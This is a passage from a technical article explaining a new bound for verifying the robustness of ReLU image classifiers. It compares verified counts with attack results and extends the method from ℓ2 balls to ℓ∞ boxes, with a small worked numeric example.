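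On the MLP, the new method with branching verified 99 images and the 2026 attacks failed on 101, so even a perfect verifier could have proved at most two more images robust. On the five networks without small norms, the gap between the number of images verified and the number on which attacks failed ranges from 4 to 29, which leaves more room for a tighter bound or a longer search to verify more images.

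### Boxes

Chiu and colleagues experiment only with ℓ2 balls, but an appendix extends the theorem to other norms, including the ℓ∞ norm that defines a box. In a box, each input has its own limit rather than a shared limit on total distance. Each row of M therefore gets its own σᵢ, and the bound uses the sum of these values instead of the largest. The verifier no longer has to enclose the box in a ball, a step that had kept the 2025 method from doing well on boxes.

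In the tilted-ellipse example, if x₁ and x₂ can each take any value from −1 to 1, the true minimum of −ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) is still −2. The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −2.5. The 2025 method gives −2.62 because it first encloses the square in a disc. The new formula, with the same slopes of −½, gives −2.15.

In this small case, a bound derived from an SDP is tighter than the triangle relaxation on a box and needs no SDP solver. The comparison may be less favourable on real images, because any looseness in the row sums adds up over hundreds or thousands of pixels. The paper reports no experiments on boxes, the input sets on which β-CROWN and its successors are strongest.
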